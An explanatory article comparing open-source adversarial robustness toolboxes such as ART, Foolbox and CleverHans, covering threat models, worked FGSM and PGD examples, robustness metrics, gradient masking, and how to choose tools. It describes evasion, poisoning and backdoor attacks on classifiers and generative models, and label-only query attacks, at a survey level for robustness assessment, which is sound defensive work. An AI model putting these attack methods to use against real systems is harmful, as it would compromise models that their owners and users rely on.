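# Comparing and Choosing AI Robustness Toolboxes

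## What robustness toolboxes do and what they measure

A robustness toolbox is a software library that attacks a machine-learning model so that the model's owner can learn how it behaves under attack before an attacker does. The older toolboxes mostly target classifiers, which are models that sort an input, such as a photograph or a program file, into one of several classes. Each toolbox provides a collection of published attacks through one interface, and some add defences and robustness metrics. Three open-source Python libraries appear often in this literature: CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART).

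These attacks produce adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes the model answer wrongly, often with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a simple model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images in which the attack had shifted each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. A change that large is visible, but the researchers also changed a large network's answer on a photograph by shifting pixels by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

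Random testing would rarely find such inputs. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). An attack instead searches for inputs that cause failures.

### The attacker on paper

A model's robustness is always relative to a particular attacker, and the threat model describes what that attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change.

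An untargeted attack tries to cause any mistake, while a targeted attack tries to cause one particular wrong answer. A malware author needs the detector to classify a malicious file as benign and gains nothing from the opposite error.

An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which show how the model's loss (its training measure of error) responds to a small change in each part of the input. A black-box attacker has none of this information and can at most query the model. Some black-box attacks need the model's scores for each class, while others need only the final label. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example the architecture and training data but not the parameters. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More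 Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a no-box level, with no direct access to the model, and explains that white-box testing became the norm because it permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but the reverse does not hold.

Attacks also differ in which part of the system the attacker can reach. Evasion attacks alter the input to a trained model. Poisoning attacks alter the training data, sometimes to plant a backdoor, such as one that makes a sign classifier read any stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. Extraction attacks copy the model by querying it, and inference attacks reveal facts about its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards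 and Technology, lists evasion, data poisoning and privacy breach among its keywords. The remaining definitions here cover evasion, because the libraries began with it and most published robustness figures for classifiers concern it.

An evasion attacker who could change anything would always succeed, for example by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Tests therefore limit the change to a perturbation budget, written ε. What ε means depends on the norm used to measure the change. The ℓ0 norm counts how many components (such as pixels) differ. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, and the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest single change, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can change every pixel, but none by more than ε. Repainting a few pixels is a small change in ℓ0 and a large one in ℓ∞, while adding faint noise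 to the whole image is large in ℓ0 and small in ℓ∞.

Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not keep to norm budgets. A malware author, for example, can rewrite half the file as long as it still does its damage. They defend norm budgets by arguing that a model which fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. A bad score therefore predicts performance outside the test much better than a good score does.

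### FGSM and PGD, by hand

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, needs a single gradient. Write J(θ, x, y) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on input x with true label y. The adversarial example is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The attack checks whether raising or lowering each component of the input increases the loss, then shifts every component by ε in the direction that increases it.

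For example, a classifier with two input features, weights w = (2, −1) and no bias term outputs "positive" when the score w·x is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.2) scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. If "positive" is the right answer, the loss grows as the score falls, so moving each feature against the sign of its weight increases the loss. This means lowering the first feature and raising the second. Changing each feature by ε = 0.3 in these directions gives the input (0.2, 0.5), which scores 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the label flips.

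The score fell by 0.9, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.3 × 3. No other change within this ℓ∞ budget lowers the score more, so FGSM is exact on a linear classifier. With n features and an average absolute weight of m, the score moves by εmn. Images are easy targets because they have so many features that small changes to each add up to a large change in the score.

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. That claim has held up less well than the attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random directions. The toy classifier shows how the method works but is a poor guide to what happens inside a deep network.

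If the loss surface bends, one long step may miss what several short ones would find. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the short ones. In the ℓ∞ version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where L is the loss, α the step size and Π the projection, which returns any point that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget that just means clipping each component to within ε of its original value. With α = 0.1 on the toy classifier the score goes 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and then stays put, because the projection cancels every further step. FGSM is the case of one step of full length.

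On a deep network, the gradient changes as the attack proceeds, so the starting point can affect the result. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted PGD from random points within the perturbation budget, 100,000 times for each of a handful of images. The runs ended at similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that their search might have missed isolated points with much higher loss.

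### What the scores count

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, had a robust accuracy of 46% against their strongest attacks.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 450 of those. Robust accuracy is 45%. The success rate is 50% if only the 900 count as attempts, and 55% if the 100 images that the model already had wrong count as successes. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input has to be classified correctly, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

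Both figures usually come from a fixed-budget attack: set ε, push the loss as high as possible inside it, count the errors. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest change that flips the label. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, built their library around this second kind and define a model's robustness as the minimum perturbation averaged over many inputs. For the toy classifier anyone can work out the minimum with a pencil:

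| Norm | Size of the FGSM change (−0.3, +0.3) | Smallest change that brings the score to zero |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 2 features | 1 feature |
| ℓ1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| ℓ2 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 0.27 |

A fixed-budget ℓ∞ test labels this input "robust" at ε = 0.25 and "broken" at ε = 0.3. Both results follow from its minimum-norm distance of 0.27. Sorting these distances across a test set gives a curve of attack success rate against budget, which is more informative than the success rate at a single chosen budget.

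Both kinds of attack go by the same names. FGSM in Foolbox searches for the smallest ε that works and needs no ε from the user. FGSM in ART runs at a given ε or, in an extended mode, raises ε step by step until the label changes or ε reaches a set maximum. Similar metrics also differ between toolboxes. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a metric called empirical robustness, which is also an average minimum perturbation, but it averages over successful attacks only and divides each perturbation by the size of the input. Its values therefore aren't comparable with Foolbox's. If the attack fails on 95 images out of 100, for example, empirical robustness is calculated from the other five alone.

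### Why a failed attack proves little

When FGSM fails on a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ budget, the failure proves that no adversarial example exists within that budget, because no attack is stronger. This doesn't hold under an ℓ1 budget, even for the toy classifier with two weights. For ℓ1, Nicolae and colleagues' FGSM formula scales the whole gradient to length ε. With a budget of 0.45, it moves the input from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.35), where the score is 0.05 and the label stays the same. Lowering only the first feature by 0.45 would give (0.05, 0.2), where the score is −0.1 and the label changes, so FGSM missed an adversarial example within the budget.

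For deep networks, Rauber and colleagues call finding the smallest perturbation that fools the model close to impossible in practice. They recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the best result for each input. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *New CleverHans Feature* that the measured error rate is only a lower bound on the true one, because a successful attack proves an error but a failed attack doesn't show that the next one will fail. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound. In his smallest example, there are two images and two attacks, and each attack fools the model on a different image. Reporting only the strongest attack gives an error rate of 50%, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each image gets 100%.

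Some defences make attacks fail by hiding or distorting the gradients the attacks follow, without making the model any safer. This is called gradient masking, and it makes measured robust accuracy misleadingly high. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on this effect. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat model set by each defence's own paper. The paper also listed signs of gradient masking, such as single-step attacks that beat iterative ones. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence did not mask gradients, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues,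 2022) argues that the signs do not cover every case.

Only a certificate, which is a proof that no change within the budget alters the output, can establish that a model is robust on a given input. Carlini and colleagues observe that such proofs often require a network designed with the proof in mind. They also cover only the inputs for which they have been computed. Most assessments therefore rely on attacks, so their results depend partly on the quality of the attack.

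### Inside a toolbox

A typical run starts with a model wrapper, which gives the attack code a standard way to get predictions and gradients from models written in different frameworks, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. In ART, black-box attacks need only a wrapper that supplies predictions, while white-box attacks also need gradient functions. The user then picks an attack, sets its norm and budget, and supplies a batch of inputs. The attack returns altered inputs of the same shape, the model classifies them, and a metric summarises the effect on its predictions. Foolbox also lets the user choose the distance measure and the criterion for success separately. The criterion can be as specific as pushing the correct class out of the model's top few predictions.

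The libraries differ most in their defences. CleverHans offers adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data. ART adds filters, such as JPEG compression, that clean up inputs, and detectors that flag suspicious inputs at run time. It also has a method for finding poisoned training data, although version 1.0.0 includes only evasion attacks. Rauber and colleagues list no defence modules for Foolbox.

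A toolbox user still has to supply the model, the data and the rules of the test. A leaderboard fixes all three and publishes scores for named models. This helps people choose among those models but is of little direct help to someone with their own model. A testbed supplies datasets, models and attack scenarios and runs the whole experiment. It may use a toolbox to carry out the attacks.

### Where the libraries came from

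CleverHans appeared in 2016 and is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) lists it alongside AdversariaLib and ALFASVMLib, two libraries from the University of Cagliari. CleverHans was meant to make benchmark results comparable. In *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) observed that high accuracy under attack might indicate a robust model or merely a weak implementation of the attack, and that without shared code nobody could tell which. They therefore treat any bug fix that changes a benchmark result as a major version change.

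They also promised too much when they wrote that researchers using CleverHans could be assured that high accuracy meant a robust model. Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) made a similar claim, limited to the best known attacks. His point about lower bounds, from the same year, is a better guide. Shared code lets two teams compare their results, but it doesn't make an old attack effective against a new defence.

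Foolbox followed in 2017. Rauber and colleagues complained that the code for most attacks was either unavailable or tied to a single framework, and that implementations of the same attack differed in so many details that nobody could compare their results directly. Foolbox worked with six frameworks and offered reference versions of more than 15 attacks. IBM's ART came in 2018 and covered decision trees and support vector machines as well as neural networks. Each library that set out to provide the standard version of FGSM added another version of it. Implementations still differ. *AttackBench* (2024) compares more than 100 of them and found flaws that keep many from reaching better solutions or from running at all.

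Toolkits for text arrived in 2020. A word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.03, so text attacks substitute other words. For example, textfool, an early tool that the 2017 survey also lists, replaced words with dictionary synonyms. Scanners for language models, such as garak, PyRIT and Giskard, came later. They send test prompts to a model and automatically evaluate its replies.

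## Starting from published feature comparisons

An assessor who needs a toolbox can start with published comparisons. Many of these are feature comparisons, which list each toolbox's attacks, defences and supported frameworks, and often how many people use or maintain it. People can compile these lists from documentation and project pages without attacking a model.

### The comparisons

*Advancing Trustworthy AI* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares eleven toolboxes to help readers choose one by its features. According to *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026), the comparison used documentation and repository metadata (the public statistics on each project's code page) to evaluate community support, popularity and versatility. Judging these three criteria doesn't require running an attack, and none of them measures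 how well the attacks work.

Owotogbe and colleagues started a larger survey from the same eleven toolboxes. Ten are clear from their data: ART, CleverHans, Foolbox, AdverTorch, AdvBox, DEEPSEC, Counterfit, TextAttack, OpenAttack and Robustness Gym. They list the eleventh as RobustVLM but probably meant DeepRobust, because the search terms they drew from the eleven projects include "deeprobust".

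They then searched GitHub with 43 search terms. For each term, they kept up to ten of the most-starred projects and up to ten results from a code search. They screened the resulting 334 new candidates by hand and kept 17, bringing the total to 28 tools. For each tool, they recorded the numbers of attacks, defences, stars and contributors, and the years of the first and last commits. All figures are as of January 21, 2026. Owotogbe and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether anyone still maintains these tools, but their table also serves as a recent feature comparison.

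RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, published a shorter overview of eight toolkits. It gives advantages and drawbacks in a few lines each, without scores or test results. Five of the eight also appear in Agarwal and Nene's comparison: ART, CleverHans, Foolbox, AdverTorch and Robustness Gym. The other three are Alibi Detect, Evidently AI and Fiddler AI, which monitor data drift, an unexpected change in the data that reaches a model after deployment. Of these three, only Alibi Detect also covers adversarial inputs. AdverTorch is Borealis's own product, but the overview describes it as suitable for research rather than production.

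Yee (2025) maintains a spreadsheet of AI testing tools, last updated in August 2025, that includes ART alongside tools for language models. Yee describes ART as meant for general machine-learning systems, "not just language generation". The columns include each tool's target, the risks it covers, its interface, its inputs and outputs, and whether it can hold a multi-turn conversation with the model under test. The spreadsheet is useful for someone who doesn't yet know what kind of tool they need.

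Hu's *A Survey of Adversarial Example Toolboxes* (2021) and Asha and Vinod's *Evaluation of adversarial machine learning tools for securing AI systems* (2022) cover similar ground, but their age limits their use for choosing a toolbox today. Eight of the 28 tools in Owotogbe and colleagues' table have a first commit in 2023 or later, so neither work could have covered them.

The table below gives the January 2026 figures from Owotogbe and colleagues for the ten toolboxes that are certainly in Agarwal and Nene's set.

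| Toolbox | Stars | Contributors | Attacks | Defences | Last commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 6,402 | 108 | 18 | 1 | 2023 |
| ART | 5,784 | 109 | 74 | 37 | 2025 |
| TextAttack | 3,348 | 56 | 16 | 0 | 2025 |
| Foolbox | 2,936 | 32 | 55 | 0 | 2024 |
| AdvBox | 1,409 | 12 | 12 | 5 | 2022 |
| AdverTorch | 1,363 | 16 | 30 | 7 | 2022 |
| Counterfit | 904 | 7 | 82 | 0 | 2025 |
| OpenAttack | 764 | 12 | 15 | 0 | 2022 |
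| Robustness Gym | 445 | 6 | 19 | 0 | 2021 |
| DEEPSEC | 226 | 1 | 16 | 13 | 2019 |

### Where they agree

The comparisons agree when the differences between toolboxes are large. RBC Borealis credits ART with a wide range of defences, and Owotogbe and colleagues count 37, nearly three times as many as in any other tool they studied. Neither found any defences in Foolbox. Both also describe the field as mostly concerned with deliberate attacks. RBC Borealis lists this narrow focus as a drawback of ART, and Owotogbe and colleagues found that 89.1% of the attack support across the 28 tools they studied was for evasion.

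Small differences are less reliable. RBC Borealis describes CleverHans as a library for building defences but lists "no real offering of defenses" among its drawbacks. Owotogbe and colleagues count one defence. These descriptions probably refer to the same small amount of code, and whether a feature table credits CleverHans with defences depends on how generous the person compiling it is.

Foolbox is a harder case because the software has changed. Rauber and colleagues' 2017 version supported six frameworks and didn't need an ε from the user. RBC Borealis lists three frameworks and cites the need to choose an ε as a drawback. Both descriptions can be right for different versions of Foolbox, so merging them into one table row would describe a version that may never have existed.

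### From features to a ranking

A comparison that ends in a ranking has to combine its criteria somehow, and the choice can decide the result. Take CleverHans and Foolbox in the table above. Among the ten toolboxes, CleverHans ranks first for stars, second for contributors and sixth for attacks, which adds up to 9. Foolbox ranks fourth, fourth and third, which adds up to 11. The lower total wins, so CleverHans comes out ahead. If stars are left out, the totals are 8 and 7 and Foolbox wins. Nothing about either library has changed. (This is only an illustration of how such scores behave, and Agarwal and Nene's own scoring may work differently.)

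ART's position depends less on the weighting. It ranks first or second in every numerical column, so almost any reasonable weighting would put it at or near the top. That makes ART a sensible first candidate for someone who wants one general library, but the ranking doesn't show that ART's version of any particular attack is better than Foolbox's.

Some features also have drawbacks that a comparison table doesn't show. *Tools and Practices for Responsible AI Engineering* (2022) criticises large libraries that try to work with every framework, including ART, Foolbox and CleverHans. It argues that they rely heavily on research code to support recent techniques, which can leave them with brittle code that suits only one domain or even one dataset, and that supporting several frameworks makes the code hard to build on. The paper presents a rival toolbox, so its authors had a reason to find fault,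 and it gives no measurements to support either point. Still, the criticism is plausible enough to matter to a team that plans to modify attacks. If the team works only in PyTorch, it gains nothing from TensorFlow support and may have to read through the extra code to make its changes.

### What a count of attacks leaves out

The number of attacks is the easiest figure to compare and probably the most misleading, partly because there is no agreed definition of a single attack. A library that offers PGD under three norms might be counted as having one attack or three. FGSM is a special case of PGD, yet a library that provides both gets credit for two.

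Counts of ART's attacks and defences differ between sources. ART's website, which the Linux Foundation hosts, listed 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules in April 2024. Less than two years later, Owotogbe and colleagues counted 74 attacks and 37 defences. Most of the gap probably comes from a different counting rule. ART may have gained some attacks in between, but its development was slowing down. In Owotogbe and colleagues' data, 296 of its closed pull requests (proposed code changes) were created in 2021 and only 60 in 2024. Someone who compared the website's 39 attacks for ART with Owotogbe and colleagues' 55 for Foolbox would conclude that Foolbox has more, but Owotogbe and colleagues counted both toolboxes and found more attacks in ART, 74 to 55.

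Counterfit has the most attacks, at 82, but only 64 commits, compared with 13,057 for ART. With fewer commits than attacks, it probably gets most of its attacks from other people's code. If that code comes from another library in the table, the table counts the same implementations twice, and an assessor who installs both tools gets fewer distinct attacks than the two counts add up to.

Even a consistent count of attacks wouldn't measure their combined strength. On a linear classifier with an ℓ∞ budget, FGSM alone finds the worst case, so 81 further attacks couldn't lower robust accuracy. On a deep network, the benefit of more attacks depends on whether they succeed on different inputs. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images correctly, and one toolbox has ten attacks that all fool it on the same 400. Robust accuracy is 60%. A second toolbox has only two attacks, but one fools the model on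 those 400 images and the other fools it on a different 300. If an image counts as a failure when either attack succeeds, robust accuracy is 30%.

AutoAttack, one of the 28 tools, contains four attacks meant to run together as one standard test. It ranks near the bottom by number of attacks, far below Foolbox, which has 55. Experiments such as those in *AttackBench*, which ran the implementations against the same models, are needed to tell whether four well-chosen attacks work better than 55.

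The count also mixes attacks that serve different purposes. Most are evasion attacks, so an assessor worried about poisoned training data may find only a handful of relevant attacks in a library that has dozens.

### What GitHub stars measure

GitHub users star a project to bookmark it or show interest, so star counts indicate how many people have noticed it. Owotogbe and colleagues warn against treating stars as evidence of practical use, because they don't measure package downloads, other software that depends on the library, or use inside companies.

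Stars also accumulate, so a high total can reflect past popularity. CleverHans has the most stars of any tool in the survey, but it received nearly half of them before 2019. Its yearly gain fell from 972 in 2019 to 221 in 2025, while ART's rose from 614 to 837. Ranked by stars gained in 2025 alone, CleverHans is fourth, behind ART, TextAttack and PromptBench, a tool for testing language models.

Popularity is a poor guide to maintenance too. Owotogbe and colleagues called a project active if its main branch had received a commit in the 180 days before their cut-off date. Nine of the 28 tools had more than 1,000 stars, but only one of them, ART, was active. The other four active projects, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, LLMart and ASTRA-RL, each had 242 stars or fewer. PromptBench had 2,771 stars, but its owner had already archived it, making the code read-only.

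Many of the unpopular tools in the survey were also inactive, and in several cases the small projects were also the newer ones, so these results don't show that obscure tools are better maintained. A high star count is at least a reason to expect that other people have tried a library and written about their problems, but it has to be considered alongside the date of the last commit.

Even the leading project depends on few people. The Linux Foundation's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page, part of a service that rates the health of open-source projects, gave ART 43 points out of 65 in July 2025, a rating of "Fair". The slow pace of development lowered the score. Of the 109 people who have contributed code to ART, three were active maintainers at the time, and the median response time was 30 days. The same page describes ART's commits as consistent and its maintainers as responsive, which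 is hard to reconcile with the low mark for pace and the 30-day response time, so automatic health scores also need to be checked by hand.

Star counts can also affect which tools a comparison includes. Owotogbe and colleagues' project search kept only the ten most-starred results for each term, so it could easily have missed a good tool with few stars. Their 28 tools also leave out popular ones such as garak, PyRIT and Giskard, although their criteria would seem to admit any open-source Python tool for adversarial testing. A tool's absence from a comparison is therefore weak evidence against it.

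### How quickly the tables date

Agarwal and Nene's comparison appeared in February 2025. Eleven months later, only one of the eleven toolboxes it covered, ART, met Owotogbe and colleagues' definition of active. Five of the others had already gone without commits for years when the comparison came out: AdverTorch, AdvBox and OpenAttack since 2022, Robustness Gym since 2021 and DEEPSEC since 2019.

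RBC Borealis's entry for Robustness Gym is out of date. It quotes the project's promise to support "the entire spectrum of evaluation methodologies" and lists only one drawback, that the tool is still in early development. The project has 48 commits in all, and development stopped in the year after it began. A reader today might mistake it for a promising new tool.

A feature table without dates can rank an inactive toolbox highly. DEEPSEC has 13 defences, which would put it second of the ten toolboxes, behind ART, in a table sorted by defence support. But its code came from one contributor in five commits, all in 2019. DEEPSEC may still run, and Owotogbe and colleagues stress that an inactive project isn't necessarily unusable. However, the frameworks it depends on and the attacks that defences have to withstand have changed a great deal since then.

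A dormant library's list of attacks stays correct as long as nobody changes the code, but the library falls behind current frameworks and attacks. Feature tables rarely show this. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that anyone who relies on a tool for safety evidence record its exact version, the date, the supported framework versions and the maintenance status, along with the rule used to assign that status. Adding these columns to a feature table would make it much more useful, because readers could see which rows need checking again.

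### What a table can settle

A feature table can show that a toolbox offers a certain kind of test. To know whether that test is the right one, an assessor first needs a precise claim to test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) says that such a claim must specify the system under assessment, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions under which it must do so, and the threshold for passing. In the paper's example, an image classifier must keep a stated minimum accuracy when the images contain random noise of a stated severity. The paper also says that evidence from one kind of disturbance doesn't establish robustness to every other kind.

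For that classifier, a table could show which toolboxes can add the right noise, but not whether the classifier passes. A toolbox with seventy attacks and no noise function would be useless for this purpose. Most of the 28 tools in the other survey deal only with adversarial robustness, so an assessor testing this claim could rule out many of them.

This kind of exclusion is the best argument for feature tables. They take little work to make, because most of the information is public and nobody has to train or attack a model. They also cover far more tools than any one team could install and try.

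Suppose an assessor wants a single library that can both attack and defend an image classifier and has had at least one commit in 2025. Of the 28 tools in Owotogbe and colleagues' table, 13 include defences, and five of those had a commit in 2025: ART, DeepRobust, RobustVLM, ByzFL and AI Robustness Platform. RobustVLM is for models that combine images and text, and ByzFL is for federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. Excluding these two leaves ART, DeepRobust and AI Robustness Platform. AI Robustness Platform has one contributor and four stars, so its code is worth checking before relying on it. This search takes a few minutes, and three libraries are few enough to install and test on the assessor's own model.

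This method relies on the zeros in the table being correct. Owotogbe and colleagues list TextAttack as having no defences, but they also list model training among the stages it supports, which may well mean adversarial training. Someone looking for a way to harden a text classifier might discard TextAttack because of how the people who compiled the table defined "defence". When a tool fits in every respect but one, the assessor should check that entry against the current documentation before ruling the tool out.

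## Matching attack coverage to the threat

Whether a toolbox can run the attack an assessor is worried about depends on the attack class, the data type, the attacker's access and the model's task.

The table below describes eight toolboxes in these terms, including two not mentioned earlier, Torchattacks and URET. Torchattacks (Kim, 2020) is a library of attacks for generating adversarial examples and checking the robustness of PyTorch models. URET, from IBM, builds attacks from changes the user has marked as allowed.

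The October 2026 counts come from the current documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and Foolbox. The January 2026 counts come from Owotogbe and colleagues, and the 2023 counts from Zheng, Yan and colleagues' *BlackboxBench* (2023), a study of black-box attacks. The counting rules differ, so small differences between rows mean nothing.

| Toolbox | Attack class | Data type | Access required | Task |
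|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Evasion (56 entries, October 2026), poisoning, extraction, inference | Images, tables, audio, video | White-box, scores or labels only | Classification, object detection, speech recognition, generation |
| Foolbox | Evasion (43 entries, October 2026) | Mostly images | White-box or labels only | Classification |
| CleverHans | Evasion (18 attacks, January 2026) | Mostly images | Mostly white-box | Classification |
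| Torchattacks | Evasion (30 attacks, 2023) | Images | Mostly white-box | Classification |
| TextAttack | Evasion (16 attacks, January 2026) | Text | Mostly scores | Classification, entailment, translation |
| OpenAttack | Evasion (15 attacks, January 2026) | Text | White-box, scores, labels or no queries at all | Classification |
| DeepRobust | Evasion and, for graphs, poisoning (10 attacks, 2023) | Images, graphs | Mostly white-box | Classification of images and graph nodes |
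| URET | Evasion | Any type for which the user defines legal changes | Model outputs | Classification |

### What breadth and specialisation cost

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is the only one of the eight that covers all four attack classes. Its inference modules can test whether a record was in the training data, guess a missing field of a record, or reconstruct training examples. Its poisoning module includes a backdoor attack on generative models, in which the attacker chooses a secret trigger and a target output, then trains the generator until the trigger produces the target. OECD's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, a catalogue entry, lists speech recognition among the supported tasks, and ART's evasion attacks include some on speech, video and object detectors.

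ART lists 56 evasion entries, but not all of them work with every framework it supports, and the summary at the top of the documentation doesn't show these gaps. Five entries name a single framework and have no counterpart for any other. The gradient attack on malware detectors, for instance, is for TensorFlow only. Other entries are versions of the same attack for different frameworks. PGD alone has four, and merging such versions leaves 47 entries. ART also supports CatBoost, a library for building models out of decision trees, but most of the well-known attacks can't run on these models because they have no gradients.

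Foolbox offers only evasion attacks, but its coverage of them goes further than ART's in places. It has separate ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions of two minimum-norm attacks, the fast minimum-norm attack and the Brendel and Bethge attack. ART's list omits the fast minimum-norm attack but includes AutoAttack and Square Attack, which Foolbox's list lacks. An assessor who wants all of these attacks needs both libraries.

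A specialised library creates extra work when the threat changes. A team that has tested an image classifier with Foolbox and then has to find out whether the model leaks its training data must wrap the model again for another library and learn that library's conventions. Teams that will only ever face evasion avoid this extra work and have a smaller library to learn.

SecML-Torch is another option besides ART for threats beyond evasion. The documentation for its *secmlt.adv.poisoning package* describes a simple backdoor attack for PyTorch. The user supplies a function that adds a trigger to an input, the label to give inputs with the trigger, and the portion of the dataset to poison. This may be enough for a team concerned only with backdoors.

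### Text and graphs

ART's evasion list contains no word-substitution attack, so an assessor with a text classifier needs a text toolkit. TextAttack builds each attack from four parts. A goal defines success, such as a changed label. A transformation generates edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym. Constraints rule out edits that damage the grammar or the meaning, and a search method selects which edits to try next. This design makes new attacks easy to build, but it also means two of the 16 attacks may differ in only one part.

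The constraints are the weak point because an automatic check can accept an altered sentence that a person would read differently from the original. The toolkit then records a successful attack even though the model was right to change its answer. Someone should read a sample of the altered sentences before trusting the attack success rate. OpenAttack has the same problem but covers more kinds of attacker, including one who edits the text without querying the model.

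DeepRobust is the only toolbox in the table with attacks on graphs, which are networks of linked items such as bank accounts and the payments between them. A graph model classifies an account partly by its neighbours, so an attacker can change the model's answer about one account by adding or removing links elsewhere. The same graph often serves as both training data and input, so a single false link can be both a poisoning and an evasion attack. The newest DeepRobust attack that Zheng and colleagues recorded dates from 2019, so the toolbox is a starting point rather than a full test.

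### An image classifier with known weights

The older libraries were built for this case, and all the image libraries in the table can handle it. The assessor needs PGD with random restarts in the norm that fits the threat, and a minimum-norm attack to show how the success rate grows with the perturbation budget. A label-only attack is also useful because it can expose gradient masking.

For a small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, ART and Foolbox both have suitable attacks, so the choice between them can rest on convenience. If the attacker can change a few pixels by any amount but none of the others, the assessor needs ℓ0 attacks. Foolbox has ℓ0 versions of both its main minimum-norm attacks, while ART has a pixel attack and an ℓ0 version of the Carlini and Wagner attack.

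Even if an attacker knows the model's weights, a norm budget may not be the right limit. Someone who wants a camera to misread a road sign will probably put a sticker on the sign, and the sticker can have any colours or pattern as long as it is small. Testing for this requires a patch attack, which optimises the contents of one region and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. ART has several patch attacks, including two for object detectors, while Foolbox's documentation lists none.

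### A remote model that returns only labels

For a model that gives the assessor neither gradients nor scores, Zheng and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that still work.

A decision-based attack starts from an input that the model already gets wrong, such as noise or a picture of something else. It moves this input towards the original image in small steps, querying the model after each one and keeping the step only if the label is still wrong. The final image looks close to the original but sits just on the wrong side of the model's decision boundary.

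A transfer attack doesn't query the target while searching for an adversarial image. The attacker runs a gradient attack on a surrogate, a local model for the same task, and sends the finished image to the target, hoping the target makes the same mistake. Any white-box library can run the gradient attack. ART's extraction attacks can also supply the surrogate by training a copy on the target's outputs.

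ART's decision-based attacks include Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and a geometric attack. Foolbox has Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and a pointwise attack that restores the original input's values one at a time. The BlackboxBench codebase has 13 decision-based, 16 score-based and 30 transfer attacks. CISA was the best decision-based attack in BlackboxBench's own tests, but neither ART nor Foolbox lists it.

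Querying a model this many times is slow and can be expensive. Zheng and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries for each untargeted attack and 100,000 for each targeted one, because most targeted attacks couldn't produce any adversarial examples with 10,000. Testing 1,000 images at the lower limit could take ten million queries. At 100 queries per second, that is about 28 hours, and testing them at the targeted limit could take more than eleven days. Foolbox's Boundary Attack runs for up to 25,000 steps by default, so an assessor who pays per query should lower that setting before starting.

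Transfer attacks avoid the query cost, but their failures are harder to interpret. In the same study, adversarial examples transferred better between models trained with the same strategy. If the target was adversarially trained and the surrogate wasn't, an attack may fail to transfer only because of that mismatch.

Most of the older toolboxes offered few black-box attacks. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison of libraries, CleverHans had one black-box attack out of 13 attacks in total, AdvBox and DeepRobust each had two out of ten, AdverTorch had six out of 24, and ART had ten out of 36. Foolbox was the exception, with 11 out of 19. The shortage is understandable, because these libraries date from a time when most researchers tested their own models and had access to the weights. But an assessor who picks one today to test a remote model has few attacks to choose from.

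Some rows in that comparison need careful reading. Torchattacks, for example, is listed with no white-box attacks and 30 black-box ones, although it is best known for gradient attacks. A footnote explains that Zheng and colleagues counted a white-box attack as black-box if anyone had evaluated it in a black-box setting, for example by transfer, unless the original paper specified otherwise. Many of the 30 therefore need the gradients of a surrogate, so an assessor who has only the remote model and nothing to train a surrogate on cannot use them.

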